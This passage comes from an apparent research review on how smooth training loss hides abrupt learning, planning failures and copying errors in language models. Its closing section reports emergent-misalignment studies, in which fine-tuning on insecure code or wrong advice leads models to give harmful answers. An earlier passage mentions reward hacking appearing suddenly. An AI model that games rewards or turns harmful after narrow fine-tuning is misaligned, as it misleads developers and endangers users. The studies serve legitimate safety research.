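The in-context learning score could also miss some learning, staying flat while a model continues learning to use context. The score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but the loss on the 50th token kept falling, so the loss on the 500th must have fallen by about as much. Olsson and colleagues suggest that keeping the gap constant as both losses fall may require new mechanisms.

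In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a visible drop in loss connected with grammar. They trained BERT, a network that fills in masked words, and looked for attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at preferring sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

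To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers added a penalty that discouraged them. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for normal ones. Rewarding the heads throughout training raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39 but left accuracy at 74%, so loss alone would have understated how much grammar these models had learned compared with the normal ones. They did do worse on other language tasks.

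The penalised models also changed in ways that the loss curve did not show. Their validation loss fell gradually after an early bend, but their performance on short excerpts with one word masked improved in a series of sharp steps, beginning with the longest excerpts.

Small models can pass through such stages in a fixed order. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Transformers trained on artificial sequences first gave every token the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each token had appeared in the context, and finally switched rapidly to basing them on which tokens tended to follow which. Learning the simpler frequency method seems to have delayed the switch to the better one.

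Most skills affect far fewer tokens than copying or basic grammar does. Olsson and colleagues write that learning arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve". Finding changes that small requires tracking the loss on individual tokens.

### A learning time for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this for ordinary language training. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at many checkpoints and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each token's history:

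loss at step a ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The learning time τ is the step at which the token is halfway through its drop, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. Suppose a token's loss goes from 5 nats to 1, with τ = 10,000 and λ = 0.002. The formula gives a loss of 4.52 at step 9,000, 3.00 at step 10,000 and 1.48 at step 11,000, so about three quarters of the improvement happens within those 2,000 steps. The fit also allows the loss to rise, in case the model forgets something.

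A token's learning pulse is the rate at which its loss falls. The pulse is close to zero for most of training and peaks at the learning time. In the example, the peak is 4 × 0.002/4, or 0.002 nats per step, and the area under the pulse is the 4-nat drop. When Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses by their peaks, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learned early and late, and for web text, mathematics and code.

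They could therefore try to rebuild the slope of the aggregate loss from just two ingredients. One was the average pulse, g. The other was the learning-time spectrum, p(τ), which is the share of tokens with each learning time. Adding up copies of the pulse, each centered on a different learning time, gives

rate of fall at step a ≈ Σ p(τ) × g(a − τ)

The result closely matched the measured slope. The spectrum roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer over a long period afterwards. On this account, the aggregate loss follows a smooth power law mainly because of when tokens are learned, and the details of each drop matter little.

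Wang and colleagues carried out more than 110 training runs. The longest trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. Another 50 trained a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 more trained models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The researchers fitted the sigmoids against data size in the set of 50 and against model size in the set of 60, so "learning time" in these sets means the amount of data or computation per token at which a token's loss drops. The reconstruction worked in all three cases.

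The researchers supported their explanation by training a small Transformer on artificial arithmetic problems of ten difficulty levels, with equal numbers of each. The model learned the levels in order, and its aggregate loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than following the power law seen with real text. So the mix of difficulties in the training data can determine the shape of the loss curve.

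A good sigmoid fit doesn't prove that learning is abrupt, since a sigmoid with a small λ fits a slow decline just as well. The individual histories that Wang and colleagues publish show concentrated drops, but they are noisy, and the researchers picked examples with a strong signal. A single sigmoid also captures only the largest change in a token's loss. There is strong evidence that tokens improve at very different times, but weaker evidence that nearly all of them improve suddenly.

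### What models learn late

Learning times are also relevant to the argument that the last small decreases in loss matter most. Wang and colleagues found that tokens in books, papers and general web text were learned earliest on average. Tokens in code were learned latest, and those in reasoning text were also learned late. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones.

They also measured how much context each token needed, meaning the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave the model 90% of its full predictive performance. Tokens that needed more context were learned later on average, and the trend continued through the longest category, more than 256 tokens. A small fall in loss late in training is therefore more likely than an early one to include progress on code, reasoning and longer-range structure. This supports Pachocki's case for taking such falls seriously. But 256 tokens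 is only a paragraph or two, so the result doesn't show when models learn to connect distant chapters.

If a model is ready to learn different things at different times, a developer should be able to speed up training by matching the text to what the model is ready to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 290-million-parameter model. They estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens and ranked text samples by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

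A related method predicted how much the model could still gain from each sample and kept adjusting the mix, which gave a speedup of about 12%. In the arithmetic experiments, where the gains were much larger, extra practice made more examples cross their transitions early but didn't consistently change how sharp the transitions were. These results show that learning times can guide training, but the researchers measured the gains in loss, so it's unclear whether the resulting model is better at anything besides prediction.

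Learning times are less useful as a warning, because a researcher can locate the middle of a drop only after seeing enough of it to fit the curve. An earlier run can provide a rough forecast. Two models learned the same arithmetic examples in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, even though their training mixes differed. The forecast was least precise for examples learned late, which a developer would most want to anticipate.

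### Splitting the loss by direction

Even the loss on one token can hide a learning event. Predicting a token may depend on several skills learned at different times, and an improvement in one may coincide with a setback in another. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating these effects.

A model's parameters can be treated as coordinates in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each training step moves the model a short distance through this space. POLCA splits the movement into chosen directions and estimates how much each one changed the loss on each example:

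contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the example's loss in that direction × distance moved

The full formula adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the model moves 0.1 units in each of two directions, and the loss on an example has a slope of −2 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The contributions are then −0.20 and +0.15 nats. The example's loss falls by only 0.05 nats because the two contributions mostly cancel.

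The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and dropped any that raised the loss overall. They added up each direction's contributions over training, which gave every token one curve per direction. They then used a clustering program to group tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter Transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 138, the units make 15, so the model has to write 5 and carry 1 to the tens. Without the carry, it will write 7 in the tens place instead of 8. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions reasonably well, because the model learned them at different times, but it didn't separate the cases that required carrying.

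| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Share of clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes split by individual parameter | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss changes split by direction (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA clustering recovered a recognisable skill, carrying, without anyone telling the program to look for it. It also found "late breakthroughs", meaning those that began after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had leveled off.

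The table probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because POLCA clusters the tokens again for every direction and so has more chances to produce one very pure cluster. But one of its two leading directions already gave a cluster in which 90% of tokens involved a carry, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The count of breakthroughs is harder to interpret because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a curve that bends gently has such a point. The 35.5% figure reflects when these clusters changed fastest and doesn't measure how abruptly they changed.

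Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Both models were tiny, and the researchers say that larger ones would probably need a less compute-intensive way to choose directions and fewer checkpoints, which would leave less information for clustering.

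### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed, and they called these abilities "emergent". The next year, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that such jumps can come from how researchers score the answers.

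Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If the digits are independent and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy per digit rises in equal steps, but the score makes it look as if the model suddenly learned to add. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for correct digits in addition problems, the larger models improved gradually and predictably.

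*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the argument is about predictability and doesn't rule out all-or-nothing scores. Someone who needs the right total has little use for a nearly correct one. But a developer who tracks only whether answers are fully correct may be surprised by an improvement that a graded measure would have shown earlier.

Some jumps remain even with graded measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. This supports using loss as a guide to ability, though researchers found the threshold by running the exams. The survey *Emergent Abilities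 in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some jumps persist as a split between random seeds, whose results cluster around two levels. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. A benchmark's graded score is an average over many questions, so, like the aggregate loss, it can improve smoothly even if the model learns each question suddenly. Smooth benchmark results therefore don't refute Wang and colleagues' findings about single tokens.

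All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the evidence from induction heads, because the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, with no threshold for passing. It can't explain the evidence on syntax either. When Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy scores with the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, the sudden changes remained. They also remained when the researchers measured progress by how far the parameters had moved instead of by training steps. Wang and colleagues also used losses, as did Kangaslahti and colleagues, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain their results, even if doubts remain about how sharp the drops are.

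*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, late 2025) is more open to challenge. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they sampled 30,000 characters of its output and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words began to jump from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The loss kept falling with no matching break.

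Hong and Hong argue that their measures avoid the objection because they use continuous statistics, such as how evenly correct words are spread through the text. But those statistics still count each word as either right or wrong. A model that writes "yo" instead of "you" gets no credit for the two correct letters, so gradual improvement on letters could produce a sudden increase in correct longer words. The model also normally wrote the most probable character, so its output could change abruptly when one character's probability slightly exceeded another's. The study shows that the model's writing changed quickly, but not that its predicted probabilities did.

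### Abrupt skills and abrupt goals

None of these experiments tested what a model pursued when it had a choice, so abrupt learning of arithmetic or grammar is not evidence that a model's goals change abruptly. A model could learn to carry digits without any change in its goals, and its goals could shift gradually even if it learned skills abruptly.

Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that dangerous behavior could appear suddenly. They cite earlier work in which reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its success is measured, emerged this way. That is a reason to test behavior at closely spaced checkpoints, including during fine-tuning. Researchers would also need a graded measure, such as the probability that a model takes a harmful action. If they recorded only the model's most likely action, a slow rise in that probability from 45% to 55% would look like a sudden change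 of goal.

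## Plans and long exact sequences

A single wrong token can ruin a long program or proof. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token and can't recover from any mistake. Its chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Its average loss still looks excellent, because a probability of 0.99 for each correct token gives a loss of only 0.01 nats per token. The total loss of 2.01 nats over 200 tokens is more informative, because e^−2.01 gives the same 13% chance of success.

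Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun have used this arithmetic to argue against models that write one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it concerns errors in carrying out a plan, not in learning one. A model that gives the right next token 99% of the time at every step has learned what to do but occasionally makes a mistake while doing it. A program that checked each step and went back after a mistake could make most of its attempts succeed. Such a program would not help a model that never learned which step to take first, and Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which ordinary training produces that failure.

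### One hard turn

The path-star task uses a graph in which several arms of nodes spread out from a central start node and never meet. Each node has a random number as its label, and an edge connects it to the next node on its arm. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then gives the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

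In a small graph with the edges 3→9, 7→5, 5→2 and 7→3, the path from the start at 7 to the goal at 9 is 7, 3, 9. This path is easiest to find by working backward, because the only edge into 9 comes from 3 and the only edge into 3 comes from 7. Working forward, the model has to choose between 5 and 3 before it has written anything that would help.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid most of this work during training. When it predicts the 9, its input already contains the correct 3, so it only has to find the edge that starts with 3. An induction head can do this, and it works for every node after the first turn. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

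The trick doesn't work for the first turn, because several edges leave the start. To predict that token, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and once it can predict the other tokens with the trick, only the loss on the first turn still trains it to do so. Partial progress doesn't lower that loss, because a model that gets even one step wrong ends up at the wrong node. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They acknowledge that the search could be much shorter if the model tends to use the same operation at every step, which is all this task requires.

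In a graph with five arms, each with five nodes counting the start, a model that has learned only the trick predicts the start and the last three nodes perfectly and guesses evenly among the five first turns. Its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first turn and 0 on the other four tokens of the answer, so the average is 0.32 nats. It gets 84% of the tokens right but finds only 20% of the paths.

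If answers like this made up 0.1% of the tokens in a corpus, a model that learned to solve the task perfectly would lower its aggregate loss by 0.001 × 0.32, or about 0.0003 nats, which is less than a tenth of the smallest variation between random seeds mentioned earlier. The loss on the first turn alone would fall from 1.61 nats to zero, but averaging over all the other tokens dilutes that improvement.

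### Training without the answer in view

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, using 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. They trained until the models got the training examples right, except on the largest graphs, where this wasn't possible. On new graphs of the same shape, all three models did about as well as guessing. The models had memorised the first turns in the training set, so even a training loss near zero would not have indicated whether they could find a route.

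Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large only on the first turn, it still scored 18.9%, about chance on graphs with five arms. So the trick prevents the models from using the other tokens to learn the first turn, but doesn't directly interfere with learning it.

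The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the answer in the model's input with a row of identical placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In the second, they kept teacher forcing but asked for the path in reverse, from goal to start, which removes the need to choose. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got right.

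| Graph (nodes per arm include the start) | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

During teacherless training, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it discovered the backward method. But teacherless training failed on the graph with 20 arms and on the one with 20 nodes per arm. It also failed for the models trained from scratch, except for the small Transformer on the simplest graph.

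Later work has had mixed results with training models to predict beyond the next token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several future tokens at once solve a star graph on which next-token training fails. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five arms and a path length of five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every path right. The models in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, solved close to 100% of the graphs in every shape tested.

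*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) had a model feed its internal states back into itself several times before choosing certain tokens, and trained those extra steps to match the tokens that came next. The model did much better than ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training text instead of the objective, by inserting nodes from further along the path as subgoals. A model trained on this text with ordinary teacher forcing could solve graphs with two arms and a path length of ten after writing its own subgoals.

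### Whether planning is what makes the task hard

If changing the text is enough to fix the failure, the next-token objective may not be the main problem. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the original failure and then varied how the task was presented. Small models that read only from left to right, as most chatbots do, solved the task in all 11 trials at each of four sizes when the prompt began with the question and kept each arm's edges together. This success proves little, because with that layout a model can find the first turn by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

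With the edges shuffled, these models never succeeded. Models with a separate component that reads the prompt in both directions succeeded in up to 5 of 11 trials, even with teacher forcing. They needed training examples that repeated the same graph with different goals. Frydenlund also proved that a left-to-right Transformer can represent a solution, so its failure to learn one doesn't come from a basic limit of the architecture.

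Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got left-to-right models to learn the task with shuffled edges. The methods included naming a random node on the arm as the goal during training instead of always naming the last one, varying the length of the arms, and hiding some of the earlier nodes of the answer. Frydenlund argues that all of these let the model practise shorter versions of the same search. Several leave the Clever Hans trick available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Every method became less reliable as the graphs grew.

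Frydenlund's most informative attempt may be one that failed, in which the models had to write out the first and last node of every arm in a fixed order before answering. They could name the first node of an arm but usually couldn't work out which last node belonged to it, even though following an arm from a known node involves no choice. Only 4 of 80 trials succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing an arm together from shuffled edges, not planning, and doubts that the failure will carry over to richer tasks.

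Bachmann and Nagarajan had speculated that this problem might affect story writing, where an author has to know the resolution before setting up the conflict, but they didn't test this and say it's unclear whether ordinary text causes the same problem. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still treats the path-star task as a standard example of the next-token objective failing. Frydenlund's results rule out the strong claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of search. But training on the original version of the task still fails, and the average loss on a mixed corpus would hardly show whether a model had learned it.

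### Why confident copying leads to mistakes

Copying a long text requires no planning, but a model can fail at it and still have a low average loss. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a Transformer copies one long string of zeros and ones with complete certainty, it must miscopy others, even though its log-perplexity on them tends to zero.

The proof applies to Transformers that read from left to right and whose position encoding meets a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common encodings do. The model must always choose its most probable token, give every token a probability above zero, and be able to copy a particular string correctly however far that string continues.

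The argument starts from an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for both. Flipping one bit in a long enough string changes a small enough fraction for the theorem to apply. If the model copies the original string correctly, its probabilities hardly change after the flip, so it writes out the original string again and gets the flipped bit wrong.

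The loss on that bit may be very high, but it is averaged with the losses on many others. If the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives the flipped one a probability of one in a million, the loss on it is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. The researchers condition the model on its own earlier output, rather than on the true bits as in teacher forcing. The two versions of the string differ in only one bit, so the average would be small either way.

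The average approaches zero only if the model copies the original with certainty. If it gives each correct bit a probability of at least 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that some miscopied strings have a log-perplexity of about −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. But a model that samples tokens from its probabilities needs far more confidence than that to copy 10,000 bits without error, as explained at the start of this section. This higher confidence also makes the model insensitive to a single changed bit.

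Veličković and colleagues also prove that training can't easily correct the mistake. As the loss on the miscopied string approaches zero, so does the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the parameters.

To test the theory, they asked Gemma 3 4B to copy rows of 0s, and rows of 0s ending in a 1, at many lengths. They also tested a small Transformer they had trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits. As the rows got longer, both models mostly kept giving high probabilities to the correct copy of the 0s, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two kinds of row also moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a general-purpose model, but we can't infer from one pair of strings how often it spoils the copying of real text.

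### How much accuracy extra confidence requires

Overconfidence, as an earlier example showed, can give the more accurate of two models a higher loss. Veličković and colleagues also worked out how much extra accuracy a given rise in confidence requires. If a model always chooses between two answers, gives its choice a probability of c, and is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

L = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

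A model that is 80% accurate with confidence 0.80 has a loss of 0.50 nats, while one that is 85% accurate with confidence 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 nats.

The more confident model would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match the other model's loss. The researchers plot this break-even accuracy for every level of confidence and call the result an iso-perplexity curve. A model below the curve has a higher loss than the original model even if it is right more often. As confidence approaches 1, the break-even accuracy approaches 100%.

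Loss can also fall while accuracy falls. A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.59. If its confidence rose to 0.80, its accuracy could fall to about 74% and its loss would still be slightly lower.

Recalibration solves the problem in this simple setting. Reducing the 85% accurate model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 lowers its loss to 0.42, and it correctly ranks first. But recalibrating requires knowing how accurate the model is on that kind of text, which is often what we want to learn from the loss.

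Veličković and colleagues looked for the same effect in a Transformer learning parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

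### Preparing for later tokens

When a Transformer predicts a token, it can use the results of computations it made at earlier positions. Next-token training therefore adjusts each computation to help with later tokens as well as the next one. The failures above do not necessarily mean that this training makes models short-sighted.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. They distinguished pre-caching, in which a model would compute something useless now because it will help later, from breadcrumbs, in which the information that helps now would also happen to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss on later tokens couldn't influence earlier computations.

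On an artificial task designed to require preparation, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one 1.03, so ordinary training had taught the model to prepare. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. On real text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Seeing earlier text therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by about 2.05 nats, and only 0.12 of that required pre-caching.

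Pre-caching became more important with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't measure preparation over longer distances. Storing a partial result for later also differs from choosing one word to make room for another.

### Rhymes and articles

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of that kind of choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model had written the word, though according to Anthropic they had guessed that it was writing word by word without much forethought. When they altered this representation, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up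 to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that fit with it. Predicting a model's later output from its internal activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but doesn't need a plan.

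Researchers tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Switching off the internal features that represented "accountant" made the larger model less likely to write "an". Planning directly lowers the loss here, since a model that anticipates "accountant" gives "an" a higher probability.

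The same models planned much less when writing verse. The researchers gave them 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The largest model succeeded about 60% of the time. In the larger models, changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second. But the earlier words in the new second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than those in the original had. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning, then look back for the rhyme as they neared the end.

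Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss. If so, planning would tend to appear late in training, when the loss is falling slowly, which fits the argument that the last small reductions in loss matter most. They also think teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the article it wrote, even if it is the wrong one.

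Other studies find signs of planning in more models, though they don't all apply such a strict test. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues could change a later rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering activations in a range of models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. Models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly stored information about the next few tokens, while those trained on a path-finding task stored a good deal about much later tokens, even when trained only on next-token loss. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that the information two models held about their future output fell off steeply with distance. This information became much stronger as the models' own output accumulated in the context, an effect that teacher-forced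 scoring on someone else's text wouldn't show. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about the future that a researcher can find inside a model and information that the model actually uses, and only experiments that change the activations can show that the model uses it.

A model can have a plan and still make a wrong prediction. Qwen3's 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models often wrote "a" where they needed "an", but they did much better when Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for the planned word. Part of the mechanism was already there but was too weak to determine the output. The path-star models, by contrast, predicted 84% of the tokens in an answer without having found a route. Loss alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model has a plan. A researcher can find out more by changing the goal and checking whether the model's first step changes with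 it.

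## Fine-tuning that changes conduct after the loss levels off

The path-star models failed to learn an ability that their developers were trying to teach. During fine-tuning, a model can instead learn its task well but also pick up conduct that nobody intended. Developers usually fine-tune a model until its loss on examples of the task levels off. Those examples may include none of the situations in which the model's conduct has changed.

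Researchers have studied this most closely in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow, flawed task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They have mostly measured the answers rather than the loss, so it takes some care to work out what a developer watching the loss would have seen.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a hidden security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. A model trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

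Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests paired with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure replies, but the requests asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither became misaligned. The educational control matters most here because it and the misaligned model were trained to predict the same code. A developer who saw only that each had learned to predict it well would have no reason to expect them to behave so differently.

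*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions from eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. That kind of training has no fixed reply to predict, so a developer would watch the reward instead of a task loss and would see a rise as success.

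The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the 20% figure came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the original eight questions and found that 7.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code.

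Rates of a few percent are also hard to interpret without a control. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, which gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when the preferences were aesthetic and 4.5% when they were scatological. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so an average rate of misconduct can hide differences just as an average loss can.

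### Whether misalignment comes after the task

In the most detailed study of timing, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They saved checkpoints during each run, which lasted about 40 steps.

To test conduct, Schreiber and Goldstein gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and had it complete each one three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning might do.

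Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had gained by then.

| Run | Share of task learned by the last safe step (%) | Last safe step (of 40) |
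|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87.2 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 98.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100 | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives further evidence that long training is a risk. Its method, which restrains internal features linked to misalignment, worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

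Schreiber and Goldstein measured the skill of writing insecure code by scoring the security of code that the models wrote for new requests, not by the loss. They therefore showed that conduct got worse after the skill had nearly leveled off, but the loss may still have been falling, since a model can keep getting better at predicting variable names and comments after it has learned to write insecure code.

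The share learned before misalignment may also be too high. The researchers searched backward from the end of training for the first checkpoint without a significant difference. If the scores fluctuated, this method could pick a late checkpoint even though an earlier one had already shown misalignment. It could also miss a real difference that was too small to be significant.

A further test suggests that some of the change came earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, such as an instruction to be evil. On three such prompts, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time at the last safe checkpoint, 52% to 53% when fully trained, and only 21% to 27% when trained on secure code instead. In this model, stopping early seems to have kept the misalignment from showing up in the ordinary test without preventing it. When told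 to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code control than to the fully trained model.

### Medical advice as the exception

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and much earlier. Here the researchers did measure progress by training loss. At the last safe checkpoint, the loss had made an average of 39% of its total drop. That checkpoint came within the first four steps for 11 of the models, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. Stopping early enough to stay safe would not have kept 90% of the improvement in any model.

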